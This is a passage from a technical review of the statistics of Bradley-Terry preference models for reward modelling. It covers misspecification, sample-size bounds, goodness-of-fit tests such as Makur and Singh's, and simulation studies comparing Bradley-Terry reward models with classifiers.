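$N_{\mathcal P}$ is the number of candidate preference functions, and $d_{\mathcal P}$, the Eluder dimension, measures how long a sequence of comparisons can continue with each one hard to predict from the earlier ones. $\eta$ is the inverse of the penalty for moving away from the original language model, and regret includes that penalty. Since total regret grows only as the logarithm of $T$, the average regret per round falls nearly as fast as $1/T$. When training uses a fixed dataset, about $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons are enough for a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, whereas earlier results for general preferences required $1/\varepsilon^2$. However, the factor $e^\eta$ can be very large, reaching about 22,000 at $\eta = 10$.

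For neural Bradley-Terry models, Sun and colleagues prove a convergence rate. They assume that the true reward is an unknown function of a known embedding with $d$ coordinates. If the resulting choice probabilities have smoothness $\beta$ and satisfy a further condition with constant $\alpha$, the divergence of the fitted probabilities from the truth falls at a rate of

$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta + d}},$$

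apart from logarithmic factors and constants. The result needs an optimisation shortfall of no more than about this size, and it caps the log-ratio of true to predicted probability so that a single near-certain mistake cannot make the divergence infinite. With $\beta = 2$, $\alpha = 1$ and ten coordinates, halving the error takes about 11 times as many comparisons. With 4,096 coordinates, the same formula would require $2^{1025}$ times as many. Real reward models learn much faster than that, presumably because human preferences depend on far fewer directions in the embedding, but the theorem does not use this.

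Neither guarantee covers misspecification. Wu and colleagues assume that the true preference function is one of the candidates, and Sun and colleagues assume a smooth true reward that their networks can approximate increasingly closely. If none of Wu and colleagues' candidates is correct, the learner may lose a fixed amount in every round, making total regret grow in proportion to $T$. Pukdee and colleagues review a large earlier literature, which also proves that maximum likelihood recovers the true scores when the data follow the Bradley-Terry model. Makur and Singh, by contrast, bound the error in the fitted scores for general choice processes, measuring that error relative to the best-fitting model.

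### Whether any misspecification makes the sample size jump

*The Deterministic Horizon* claims that the number of comparisons needed changes abruptly when the Bradley-Terry model becomes slightly wrong. For $K$ responses whose scores differ by at least $\Delta$, it says learning needs on the order of $K\log K/\Delta^2$ comparisons if the model holds exactly, but at least on the order of $K^2/\gamma^2$ if choice probabilities are off by any $\gamma > 0$. The thesis calls this a phase transition and, on this basis, recommends about 15,000 preference pairs for a running example with $\gamma \approx 0.08$, where a correct model would need about 800.

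Whether such a jump is possible depends on what is being estimated from the comparisons. If the target is the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model, there is no reason to expect a jump, because the estimation error, $\operatorname{tr}(A^{-1}G)/2n$, approaches $d/2n$ smoothly as the misspecification shrinks.

A simple argument gives the same answer for rankings. When all pairs are sampled equally, the best-fitting model ranks responses by their share of wins. Let each response meet randomly chosen rivals, and let $\Delta_B$ be the smallest difference between two true win shares. By Hoeffding's inequality, about

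$$\frac{2K}{\Delta_B^2}\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}$$

comparisons are then enough to rank every response correctly with probability $1-\delta$. This has the same $K \log K$ form as the rate for a correct model, and it holds for any choice process. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) develops algorithms on this basis, choosing each new comparison in the light of earlier results. It identifies settings in which assuming a parametric model such as Bradley-Terry does not help.

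A misspecified Bradley-Terry model cannot recover the exact choice probabilities, however much data it is fitted to. A developer who wants them would have to estimate each pair separately, and getting every probability right to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $K^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, up to a logarithmic factor. That number depends on the accuracy the developer wants, not on how wrong the Bradley-Terry model is. If the model is off by 1 percentage point and the developer can tolerate 5, the separate estimates are unnecessary.

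The thesis's formula does describe one task, which is learning the preferred response in each pair when all responses have nearly equal scores and each preference probability differs from 50% by $\gamma$ in an unpredictable direction. This takes about $1/\gamma^2$ comparisons for each of the roughly $K^2/2$ pairs. In this task, fewer comparisons are needed as $\gamma$ grows because larger differences are easier to detect.

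Taken as a general law, that dependence leads to a contradiction. In the thesis's appendix, $\gamma$ is only an upper limit on the error, so every process that satisfies the limit at $\gamma = 0.01$ also satisfies it at $\gamma = 0.1$. The worst case at 0.1 must therefore need at least as many comparisons as the worst case at 0.01. But for 500 responses, ignoring constants, the thesis's lower bound at 0.01 is 2.5 billion comparisons, and its upper bound at 0.1 is about 155 million.

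The proofs do not support the rate either. The appendix derives a requirement of $\log K/(4\gamma^2)$ and then equates it with $K^2/\gamma^2$. It justifies this step by saying that $\Delta = 1/K$, but $\Delta$ does not appear in the expression. With 500 responses and $\gamma = 0.1$, the first formula gives 155 comparisons and the second gives 25 million.

The main text sketches another argument, in which only a fraction $4/K$ of comparisons help to order two neighbouring responses and each of these carries at most about $4\Delta^2/\gamma^2$ nats of information. Combining these figures gives a requirement of order $K^2\gamma^2/\Delta^2$, which shrinks towards zero as $\gamma$ does, instead of growing. The fraction $4/K$ is also just the share of pairs that include one of the two neighbours, so it is not a result of misspecification.

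The simulations in the thesis show a steep rise in the number of comparisons needed. With 100 responses, the number went from 1,847 at $\gamma = 0$ to 15,329 at $\gamma = 0.01$, and with 500 responses it went from 19,412 to 387,241. The totals at $\gamma = 0.01$ are thousands of times smaller than $K^2/\gamma^2$, according to the thesis because its simulated errors were not the worst possible. The thesis also acknowledges that experiments at positive values of $\gamma$ cannot test for a jump at zero. In another simulation, DPO's average reward with 500 responses fell from 0.943 at $\gamma = 0$ to 0.821 at 0.1 and 0.731 at 0.2, which looks like a gradual decline.

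Independent work supports the need for quadratically many comparisons only when all structure is given up. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) cites a 2014 result that finding the best of $K$ responses and ranking all of them each take on the order of $K^2$ comparisons when the choice probabilities are unconstrained. The 2014 result does not show that a small departure from the Bradley-Terry model is enough to cause this.

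*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that with about one comparison per pair of $K$ responses, assuming only strong transitivity, the mean squared error in the probabilities falls as $1/K$, apart from logarithmic factors. The Bradley-Terry model's estimation error falls no faster, since it is also about $1/K$ nats with one comparison per pair. If the assumption is weakened to moderate transitivity, the worst-case error stays above a positive constant however many responses there are. A developer can therefore drop the logistic link with little loss of statistical accuracy, but dropping strong transitivity requires many more comparisons of each pair.

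## Statistical tests that separate misspecification from chance

A developer deciding whether to replace the Bradley-Terry model needs to know how wrong it is for the people and responses in question, but has only a sample of choices to judge from. Even if the model were exactly right, the share of people choosing each response in the sample would differ from its predictions by chance. A lack-of-fit test checks whether the differences are larger than chance can explain. This requires an estimate of chance variation that does not depend on the model, and the simplest way to get one is to have several people judge the same pair of responses.

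### Repeated comparisons as a measure of noise

The three responses have true choice probabilities of 80%, 80% and 70%. If 40 people compare each pair and the results match these probabilities exactly, 32 choose A over B, 32 choose B over C, and 28 choose A over C. With 40 independent judgements, an observed share of 80% has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, whatever the preference model. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model misses all three shares by 11.9 points, which is between 1.6 and 1.9 standard errors, so any one of these misses could easily be due to chance.

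The likelihood-ratio test combines them. It compares the probability of the data under two fits, one with a free probability for each pair and one with Bradley-Terry scores. Twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods is

$$\Lambda = 2\sum_{\{i,j\}} k_{ij}\, D\big(\hat p_{ij} \,\|\, \sigma(\hat r_i - \hat r_j)\big),$$

where $k_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons of a pair, $\hat p_{ij}$ the observed share and $\hat r$ the fitted scores. The first fit has three free probabilities and the second has two free score gaps, so the test has one degree of freedom. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the sample is large, $\Lambda$ follows a chi-squared distribution and exceeds 3.84 in only 5% of datasets. Here it is 9.07, a value that chance alone would exceed about three times in a thousand.

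Most samples will not match the true probabilities exactly, so a developer needs to know how often the test would detect the misfit. Chance adds 1 to $\Lambda$ on average, however large the sample, while misspecification adds about 0.227 for every comparison per pair. For the test to detect the misfit in 80% of samples at the 5% level, the contribution from misspecification must reach 7.85, which takes 35 comparisons per pair, or 105 in total. With eight per pair, where estimation error equals misspecification in this example, the test would detect the misfit only about 27% of the time. It reaches the 80% detection rate only when misspecification is about four times the estimation error.

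Smaller misspecification takes many more comparisons to detect. With one degree of freedom, the total needed is about 3.9 divided by the mean divergence in nats. The next table applies this formula to three examples from earlier sections.

| Source of the misfit | Misspecification (nats) | Comparisons per pair for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of 80%, 80% and 70% | 0.038 | 35 |
| Pooling annotators who want an example with annotators who want courtesy | 0.006 | About 200 |
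| Answering at random 10% of the time, with true score gaps of 2, 2 and 4 | 0.003 | About 500 |

With more responses, each pair needs fewer repeat comparisons. Ten responses form 45 pairs but have only nine free score gaps, which leaves 36 degrees of freedom. If the mean misspecification is still 0.038 nats, about eight comparisons per pair are enough, although the chi-squared approximation is rough with so few.

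The calculation assumes that the judgements are independent. If each annotator judges the same pair three times and always gives the same answer, the test counts one opinion as three and rejects a correct model about 26% of the time instead of 5%. If rankings are split into pairs, the test rejects far too rarely at its usual cut-off, because a single ranking can never contain a cycle. When all rankings of three equally good responses are equally common, it rejects fewer than one dataset in a thousand.

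### Many responses and few repeats

Preference datasets tend to have many responses but few judgements of each pair, and the chi-squared approximation is least reliable under these conditions. Makur and Singh designed a test of the Bradley-Terry model for such data. The null hypothesis is that some set of strengths reproduces the choice probabilities on every compared pair. The alternative is that their Markov-chain-based distance from the model, divided by the number of responses $n$, is at least $\epsilon$. Nonzero values below $\epsilon$ fall under neither hypothesis, because no test can reliably detect arbitrarily small departures from the model.

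The test estimates the sum of the squared errors $\Delta_{ij} = (\pi_i + \pi_j)m_{ij} - \pi_j$ from that distance. Suppose people make $k_{ij}$ comparisons shown as "$i$ against $j$". Let $s_{ij}$ be the share that $j$ wins, and $u_{ij}$ the share of all pairs of these judgements in which both went to $j$. Let $\hat\pi$ be the long-run fractions of the chain built from the observed shares, and write $c_{ij}$ for $\hat\pi_i + \hat\pi_j$. The statistic is

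$$T = \sum_{i \neq j}\left[c_{ij}^2\,u_{ij} - 2c_{ij}\,\hat\pi_j\,s_{ij} + \hat\pi_j^2\right],$$

summed over the compared pairs in both orders, and the test rejects the model if $T$ is too large.

Every pair needs at least two comparisons because of the first term. Squaring the error requires an estimate of the squared probability $m_{ij}^2$. The square of the observed share $s_{ij}$ is too high on average, because chance adds $m_{ij}(1-m_{ij})/k_{ij}$ to it. If $j$ wins 80% of the time and two people judge the pair, the squared share averages 0.72 instead of 0.64, and the excess would look like misfit even under a correct model. The first term instead uses $u_{ij}$, which averages exactly 0.64. With only one judgement, $u_{ij}$ cannot be computed, because there are no pairs of judgements to count. No other statistic can replace it, because $s_{ij}$ is then 0 or 1, and the average of any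 statistic computed from it is a linear function of $m_{ij}$, which cannot equal $m_{ij}^2$. The test also keeps the two orders of presentation separate, so it needs two judgements in each order.

The critical threshold is the smallest $\epsilon$ for which some test keeps the worst-case probability of a false alarm and the worst-case probability of a miss to a combined total of at most one half. When people compare every pair $k$ times in each order, Makur and Singh prove that it is of order

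$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{nk}}.$$

A rough calculation gives the same rate. Each pair gives an estimate of its squared error with noise of order $1/k$. Averaging over about $n^2$ pairs divides the noise by $n$, so misspecification becomes detectable once its mean square exceeds roughly $1/(nk)$, or its root mean square exceeds roughly $1/\sqrt{nk}$. With two judgements per order, quadrupling the number of responses halves the root-mean-square threshold. Makur and Singh also found that a deviation of order $1/\sqrt n$ can make the Bradley-Terry and Borda rankings disagree. This is the same order as the root-mean-square threshold when the number of repeats is fixed, so a misfit that changes the ranking may be only just detectable.

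A hard-to-detect case shows that no test can do better. In it, $n$ responses are split into two halves, and each response in the first half has a partner in the second that beats it with probability $\frac12 + \eta$. All other pairs are even, and the tester doesn't know who is partnered with whom. No test is reliable until $\eta$ is of order $1/\sqrt k$, however many responses there are. In the paper's simulations, with $k = 12$ comparisons per pair and between 32 and 128 responses, success depended on $\eta$ and hardly at all on $n$.

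The test therefore has little power to detect a misfit confined to a few pairs. With 100 evenly matched responses and 12 judgements of each pair in each order, the noise in the sum of squared errors has a standard deviation of about 3, but one pair that the model gets wrong by 40 percentage points adds only 0.32 to the sum.

The theory gives the rate at which the cut-off for $T$ should shrink, but not the constant in front. Makur and Singh suggest two ways to set it. The first simulates datasets of the same shape from random Bradley-Terry models and takes the 95th percentile of $T$. The second shuffles the real data in two steps that would not matter if the model held:

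- For each pair, pool the judgements from both orders of presentation and deal them out again at random. This removes order effects.
- Find a loop in the data, such as B beating A, C beating B and A beating C, and replace it with the same loop in reverse. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both directions are equally likely.

After many shuffles, the 95th percentile of the recalculated $T$ values is used as the cut-off. The two methods agreed closely on simulated Bradley-Terry data. The cut-off from shuffling also stayed roughly the same when the data came from a process in which each response beat every lower-ranked one 72% of the time, however far apart they ranked. Makur and Singh leave the theory of the shuffling method to future work, so there is no proof yet that its false-alarm rate is 5%.

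### Other links and sparse comparison graphs

A rejection of the Bradley-Terry model might only mean that the link is not logistic. Makur and Singh published a second test in 2025 that works for any link meeting the conditions described earlier, including Thurstone's. It randomly divides the judgements of each pair in half, fits the scores on one half by maximum likelihood, and uses the other half to estimate the fit's squared errors. The second half needs at least two judgements of each pair, so the whole dataset needs at least three of each pair. The cut-off comes from simulated datasets, without shuffling.

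The test's guarantee of order $1/\sqrt{nk}$ holds for every comparison graph, even a disconnected one whose scores cannot be fully estimated. But on sparse graphs the lower bound is much smaller, and it is not known whether a better test could reach it.

| Comparison graph | This test detects misspecification above order | No test is reliable below order |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair compared | $1/\sqrt{nk}$ | $1/\sqrt{nk}$ |
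| Fixed number of rivals per response | $1/\sqrt{nk}$ | $1/\sqrt{n^2k}$ |
| Single ring | $1/\sqrt{nk}$ | $1/\sqrt{n^2k}$ |
| Grid with its opposite edges joined | $1/\sqrt{nk}$ | $1/\sqrt{n^{7/4}k}$ |

With 1,000 responses, the two orders differ by a factor of about 32 for a ring and 13 for a grid. For the ring, a simpler test should close the gap. The only check a ring gives on the model is whether the log-odds around it sum to zero. The noise in that sum is of order $\sqrt{n/k}$. If the true sum is $S$ instead of zero, the nearest Bradley-Terry model spreads the discrepancy evenly over the $n$ pairs, so the Frobenius distance is of order $S/\sqrt n$. Testing the sum directly can therefore detect a distance of order $1/\sqrt k$, or $1/\sqrt{n^2k}$ after division by $n$, as long as each pair has enough judgements for a good estimate of its log-odds. The test does not check pairs outside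 the ring.

### Results on sport and chatbots

Makur and Singh tried the first test on sports results, where playing at home corresponds to being shown first. For one-day cricket internationals between eight national teams from 1999 to 2017, the statistic exceeded the cut-off over most of the periods tested, which they attribute partly to a strong home advantage. American football results for 15 teams from 2001 to 2016 fitted the model much better over short periods but not over long ones, probably because the teams' strengths changed. In both sports, the misfit probably comes from a condition that the plain model leaves out (venue in cricket, date in American football), and neither result is evidence of cyclic preferences.

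The 2025 paper applies the second test to the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, where people compare answers from two chatbots to the same prompt. Makur and Singh ranked the chatbots by how often they appear in the data, tested the top 5, the top 7 and so on up to the top 21, and repeated each test with different random divisions of the data. The statistic was above the cut-off in about 10% of the divisions with few chatbots, and in around 60% with 21 chatbots, for both the Bradley-Terry and the Thurstone model.

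The test becomes more sensitive as $n$ grows, so the increase does not show that the models describe larger groups of chatbots less well. The data include which answer came first, so an order effect could also contribute. The main limitation for reward modelling is that the items are chatbots, and each comparison uses a new prompt. Suppose chatbot A beats B by 3 points on half of the prompts and ties with it on the rest, while B ties with C on the first half and beats it by 3 points on the second. The pooled choices are then the same as those of the annotators who wanted an example or courtesy, and with enough data the test would reject the Bradley-Terry model even though the model is exactly right for every prompt.

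### Why testing pairs is feasible

Seshadri and Ugander prove a result that seems to rule out such tests. They study the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the assumption that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. For choices from menus of any size, IIA holds if and only if every option has a fixed strength and people choose it in proportion to that strength. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every menu has two options.

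Their theorem says that a general test of IIA needs a sample at least of order

$$\frac{\sqrt n\, 2^{n/2}}{(\log n)^{5/2}\,\delta^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of options and $\delta$ is the total variation distance to be detected. The requirement roughly doubles with every two extra options. The proof starts with people choosing at random from every menu, then makes small changes to the choice probabilities along loops that run from option to menu to option. These changes leave each option's total wins as they were, so they do not affect the fitted strengths. Each loop can go in either direction, and the number of possible combinations is so large that data from a randomly chosen one look like random choice until the sample is huge.

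The number of options matters so much because the number of menus grows exponentially with it. Twenty options form only 190 pairs but over a million menus of two or more, any of which might contain a violation. In general, the required sample grows with the square root of the combined size of all the menus. For pairs, that square root is about $n$, and the bound falls to order $n/\delta^2$. Seshadri and Ugander do not provide a test that achieves this bound, but Makur and Singh do for their own distance. Comparing every pair $k$ times takes about $n^2k$ judgements, so a threshold of $1/\sqrt{nk}$ corresponds to a sample of order $n/\epsilon^2$.

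A test that uses only pairs can't show whether the model holds for larger menus. If annotators pick the best of four responses, their choices can violate IIA even when every pair satisfies the Bradley-Terry model. A developer who wants to treat a choice from four as three pairwise wins should therefore test the four-response menus too. This is still practical if the dataset contains only a modest number of different menus.

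### What the data must contain

Repeated judgements measure noise, but they can test the Bradley-Terry model only if the comparison graph has loops. The number of independent checks equals the number of compared pairs, minus the number of responses, plus the number of separate pieces of the graph. A dataset with 100,000 prompts and two responses to each has 100,000 pairs, 200,000 responses and 100,000 pieces, so it provides no checks, however many people judge each pair. Seshadri and Ugander call a test meaningless in this case.

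Comparing every pair among four responses to a prompt provides three checks, and comparing every pair among nine provides 28. The judgements for each prompt have to come from more than one person, because a single ranking never contradicts itself. For a developer who can collect only a few comparisons, Seshadri and Ugander suggest arranging them in a ring. They reason that if violations are common, most rings will contain some, and that a developer whose test finds no violations can try other pairs.

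If every prompt has responses from the same three language models, A, B and C, one judgement of each pair per prompt can be enough to test for misspecification, provided a different person judges each pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A is exactly as likely as the reverse cycle, whatever the scores are on that prompt. The test checks whether one cycle occurs more often than the other. If A beat B 80% of the time, B beat C 80% of the time and A beat C 70% of the time on every prompt, the first cycle would occur on 19.2% of prompts and the reverse on 2.8%. About 55 prompts would be enough to detect this imbalance 80% of the time. The test would miss departures from the model that favour one cycle on some prompts and the reverse cycle on the rest.

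When each prompt has only two responses, tests can only check what the model assumes to be the same across prompts. One such assumption is that presentation order has no effect. The Bradley-Terry model has no term for order, so if the order is randomised and recorded, the first and second responses should win equally often. The reward model also makes assumptions that link prompts, because a single network scores all the responses.

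### Tests for prompts with one judgement each

Suppose that on half of the prompts in a dataset, the two responses differ by one factual error, and on the other half by four. The reward model deducts $\theta$ points per error, and training estimates $\theta$. People deduct one point per error, but they answer at random 10% of the time. With unlimited data, training gives $\theta = 0.704$.

| Extra errors in the worse response | True share choosing the better one | Model's prediction | Value of $\theta$ that fits these prompts alone |
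|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.8% | 66.9% | 0.885 |
| Four | 93.4% | 94.4% | 0.662 |

Each pair is judged only once and the comparisons form no loops, but the model has a single parameter to fit two kinds of pair that need different values. About 900 judgements of each kind are enough to detect this difference with 80% power.

White proposed a general test based on this kind of conflict, the information-matrix test. It uses the two matrices from the sandwich formula, the curvature of the loss and the covariance of the gradients, which are equal if the model is correct. For one comparison, with $y$ equal to 1 or 0 for the choice, $q$ the predicted probability and $x$ the difference in features, the two differ by

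$$(y-q)(1-2q)\,xx^{\mathsf T}.$$

The test checks whether the average of this quantity is further from zero than expected by chance. In the example, the gradients vary 12% more than the curvature implies, mostly because people choose the response with four extra errors more often than the model predicts.

The factor $1-2q$ is zero when the model predicts a 50% chance for each response, so such pairs add nothing to the average even if people strongly favour one response. A version of the test that only compares the overall size of the two matrices can also miss a large misfit. With the choices of 80%, 80% and 70%, sampled at random, the trace that measures relative size is 2.01, against 2 for a correct model. Comparing every entry avoids this, but for a network with 4,096 frozen features each matrix has 8.4 million distinct entries. In practice the developer has to pick a few combinations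 of features, and the test will not detect problems in the others.

A Hausman-type test compares two fits that should agree if the model is correct. The mix of pairs in the data affects the best-fitting scores only if the model is wrong. A developer can therefore refit the reward model with different weights on the same comparisons and check whether the scores change by more than chance would explain. In the example, prompts with one extra error give $\theta = 0.885$ and prompts with four give 0.662. The test cannot detect misspecification that shifts both fits in the same direction. It also requires the same people and conditions in both samples, because otherwise the true choice process may have changed.

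Such tests have performed poorly in economics. Hausman and McFadden's version drops one option from the menus and checks whether the fitted strengths of the others change. Seshadri and Ugander review simulations in which tests of this family often rejected data generated by a model that satisfies IIA, even in extremely large samples, and often accepted data that violated it. They add that the Hausman-McFadden test only checks whether removing one particular option changes the fit, so it would miss many violations.

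Another approach is to train a more flexible model on the same data and compare the two models' log loss on new comparisons. If the flexible model has a lower loss, the simpler one has left out something predictable. This approach needs a large test set. Even if the flexible model had learned the probabilities of 80%, 80% and 70% perfectly, it would take about 400 new comparisons to show with 80% power that it beats the Bradley-Terry model, against 105 for the likelihood-ratio test. The ratio is close to four whenever the misspecification is small and the likelihood-ratio test has one degree of freedom. In the example with factual errors, this approach would take about 7,000 new comparisons.

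A flexible model trained on limited data may perform worse than a simpler, misspecified model because of its own estimation error. If it performs better, the reason may be a better network rather than a better preference formula. In the example, deducting 0.885 points for one extra error and 2.65 for four would fit the choices perfectly with the logistic link unchanged. The random answers would then look like a real tendency to care less about each further error. With two responses per prompt, no test can distinguish these explanations.

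The simplest check is calibration within groups. A developer sorts the comparisons by something known before the choice, such as the topic, the difference in length or the annotator, and compares the average predicted preference in each group with the observed share of choices. In a group of 400 comparisons with predictions around 75%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so a gap of more than about 4 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Checking 20 groups gives a 64% probability of at least one false alarm if the groups are independent, so the cut-off should be stricter when there are many groups.

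Grouping annotators correctly can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. For the annotators who wanted either an example or courtesy, the likelihood-ratio test needs about 600 comparisons in total. If the dataset records each annotator's group, 14 judgements of A against B from each group are enough to show that the groups choose differently.

The wrong grouping hides misspecification completely, because errors within a group can cancel. For some groups, training guarantees that they cancel. In the example with 80%, 80% and 70%, the best fit matches each response's total wins. Grouping comparisons by response would therefore show perfect calibration for A, B and C, although the model is wrong by 11.9 percentage points on every pair.

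### What a test that finds nothing can show

A test may fail to reject the Bradley-Terry model because it had too little data. The 2025 paper describes the Thurstone model as a statistically accurate fit for the nine most frequent chatbots on the leaderboard, but its evidence is only that the test statistic mostly stayed below the cut-off. That could also happen if the model fit poorly and there were too little data to detect it.

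To show that misspecification is small, a developer needs a confidence interval for its size that lies entirely within a limit chosen beforehand. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right for three responses, with pairwise preference probabilities of 70%, 70% and 84.5%, and the observed shares also fit it perfectly. The 90% interval for the model's error still extends to 6.7 percentage points in either direction with 35 comparisons per pair, and to 4.0 points with 100. A developer would need about 1,250 comparisons per pair to have an 80% chance of showing that the error is below 2 points.

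In a very large dataset, the opposite mistake is more likely, which is to treat a trivial misspecification as important. With a million comparisons and one degree of freedom, the likelihood-ratio test has an 80% chance of detecting a misspecification of 0.000004 nats. For preference probabilities near 50%, this is an error of about 0.14 percentage points, which would rarely matter for training.

When each pair has only one judgement, no amount of data can show that misspecification is small. Suppose a reward model gives one response a 75% chance of being chosen in each of a large group of pairs, and people choose that response in 75% of the pairs. Each pair might really have a choice probability of 75%, in which case the model's predictions are exactly right. Or everyone might choose the favoured response in three quarters of the pairs and the other response in the rest, for reasons the model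 cannot detect. The misspecification would then be 0.56 nats per comparison, about 15 times that of the three-response example. Single judgements look the same in both cases. A second judgement of each pair, by a different person, would distinguish them, because the two people would agree 62.5% of the time in the first case and always in the second.

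## Simulations in which the true preference process is known

Developers can only estimate misspecification from real preference data, because the true choice probabilities are unknown. In a simulation, the experimenter sets those probabilities and can measure both misspecification and estimation error exactly. The experimenter gives every response a true reward, picks a rule that turns rewards into choice probabilities, and draws labels from those probabilities. The experimenter can then change the misspecification by changing the rule, or change only the estimation error by drawing more labels. Training on the probabilities instead of on sampled labels directly gives the best-fitting model for the compared pairs.

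### Annotators who break the Bradley-Terry rule

The simulator in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* adds a cycle to a Bradley-Terry process. With its default settings, the probability of choosing option $j$ over option $k$ is

$$\sigma\big(u_j - u_k + \gamma C_{jk}\big),$$

where $u$ is a score, $C$ is a fixed matrix of cyclic preferences and $\gamma$ sets the size of the departure. The experiment keeps the sample at 2,000 and raises $\gamma$ from 0 to 4. To see what these values mean, suppose three responses are equally good and $C$ favours A over B, B over C and C over A by one unit each. The misspecification is then 0.03 nats at $\gamma = 0.5$, 0.11 at $\gamma = 1$ and 0.60 at $\gamma = 4$. At $\gamma = 4$ people choose A over B 98% of the time, and the best-fitting model still predicts 50%.

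The next table shows the expected divergence from the true probabilities, in nats, as the sample grows for five kinds of annotator, each with a fixed preference process. The calculations use the large-sample formula for estimation error and equal numbers of comparisons for each of three pairs.

| Simulated annotators | 300 comparisons | 3,000 | 30,000 | Sample at which the two errors are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
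| Follow the Bradley-Terry model | 0.0033 | 0.0003 | 0.00003 | None |
| Answer at random 10% of the time (true gaps of 2, 2 and 4) | 0.0059 | 0.0029 | 0.0026 | 390 |
| Half want an example, half want courtesy | 0.0097 | 0.0068 | 0.0065 | 150 |
| Choose 80%, 80% and 70% | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 25 |
| Cycle with $\gamma = 1$ | 0.114 | 0.111 | 0.111 | Under 10 |

The curve for the annotators who sometimes answer at random is still falling at 300 comparisons and nearly flat at 3,000. The curves for the last two groups are already flat at 300. A flat curve does not prove misspecification, because in the synthetic experiment by Pukdee and colleagues, the error in the scores levelled off even when the data followed the Bradley-Terry model.

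A wrong link distorts the order of responses less than it distorts the probabilities. If all pairs are equally common, a better response wins more often under any increasing link, so the Bradley-Terry fit ranks it higher. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) relies on a related result from 1989, that a wrong link typically multiplies all the parameters by an unknown constant. Its simulation concerns language models answering test questions, not pairwise choices. It compares how well a model with the wrong link and a correctly specified model rank the true abilities. It argues that the first has an advantage because it also uses the length of each chain of reasoning, and this extra information can make up for the wrong link.

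With limited data, learning the link may still improve the ranking. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) fits an increasing curve in place of the logistic one. Over 1,000 trials on each of three kinds of synthetic "Cauchy" data, it ranked the items better than the Bradley-Terry model in most cases. A Cauchy link allows many more upsets than a logistic link with the same slope at zero. When one response leads by 5 points, the worse one wins 7.9% of the time under the Cauchy link, compared with 0.7% under the logistic link.

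Mixed populations are easy to simulate. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own reward function, and each query goes to an annotator drawn at random. The pooled choices generally do not follow the model, as with the annotators who wanted an example or courtesy. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that differences in what evaluators pay attention to can also produce cycles, even when no evaluator holds cyclic values.

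The measured effect of leaving out a relevant covariate (a measured feature of a comparison, such as which team plays at home) depends on how one scores the models. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) simulates 100 items, compares each of the 4,950 pairs once, and includes two covariates that affect the result. It fits the correct model, a model with one covariate missing, and the plain Bradley-Terry model. It then compares two models by counting how often the first gives the observed result a higher probability than the second. The correct model did so in far more than half of the comparisons. This count can mislead. If the true probability of a win is 30%, and the correct model predicts 30% while another predicts 20%, the correct model scores higher only when the win occurs, which is 30% of the time.

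When the experimenter knows how the judge decides, the training loss can include the judge's rule. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) studies models that predict the outcomes of actions. A judge sees two possible outcomes and declares a winner or a tie. One loss applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the model's own outcome probabilities, and the other is the likelihood of the judge's label under the judge's actual rule. The first loss can be used without knowing the judge's rule, but its best fit depends on the judge and how the pairs were drawn, as well as the true outcome probabilities. For example, a judge who always picks the more likely of two outcomes would push a correct estimate of 60% towards 100%. The second loss avoids this distortion, but outside a simulation the judge's rule is usually unknown.

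### The right probabilities or only the right order

Sun and colleagues tested whether a reward model needs the Bradley-Terry formula. They used prompts from Anthropic's Harmless and Helpful datasets, each with about 42,000 training prompts. The responses came from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and a fine-tuned version of each. Each of these six models generated ten responses to every training prompt and 500 to every test prompt. Publicly available reward models scored the responses, and these scores served as the true reward.

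The simulated annotator picks the response with the higher true reward with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap in reward between the two responses and $\beta$ is the annotator's sensitivity to that gap. The annotator therefore mislabels pairs with a small gap more often than pairs with a large one.

| Sensitivity $\beta$ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
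| Wrong labels | 37–38% | 33–34% | 28–30% | 14% | 9% | 5% |

Sun and colleagues crossed these six noise levels with four dataset sizes (5,000 to 40,000 labels), three ways of choosing pairs and three reward models. They ran everything with five random seeds, for more than 12,000 runs in total. The first reward model was a small network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The other two, a network of the same design and a set of decision trees, were ordinary classifiers. A classifier takes one response at a time, learns to predict whether it was chosen or rejected, and uses the log-odds of "chosen" as the score. Sun and colleagues evaluated each reward model by the true reward of the response it scored highest out of 500.

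The classifiers did better overall. With $\beta = 1$ they beat the Bradley-Terry model at every dataset size, and their performance fell less as the labels became noisier. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

This result is striking because the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model at every noise level, since $\beta$ only multiplies the scores. The Bradley-Terry model therefore had the right formula and the classifiers did not. Suppose three responses have true scores of 2, 0 and −2 and every pair is equally common. The best response wins 93.1% of its comparisons, so with unlimited data a classifier gives it a score of 2.61 and gives the middle response 0. The classifier ranks the responses correctly, but under the Bradley-Terry formula this gap would mean a 93.1% chance of choosing the best response over the middle one, when the true chance is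 88.1%.

The classifiers' advantage on noisy labels must therefore come from estimation or training, not from a better description of choice. Sun and colleagues used one default setting for each type of model, without tuning, so a better-tuned Bradley-Terry network might close the gap. All the reward models also take Gemma 2B embeddings of the responses as input, and these may not contain everything that determines the true reward. That would be misspecification in the network, shared by all the models.

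Choosing the best of 500 responses uses only their order, so the experiment could not have shown any benefit from accurate probabilities. The choice also depends almost entirely on the top of the ranking. A reward model that ranks the worst of 500 responses first and the others perfectly gets 99.6% of the pairs right but always picks the worst response.

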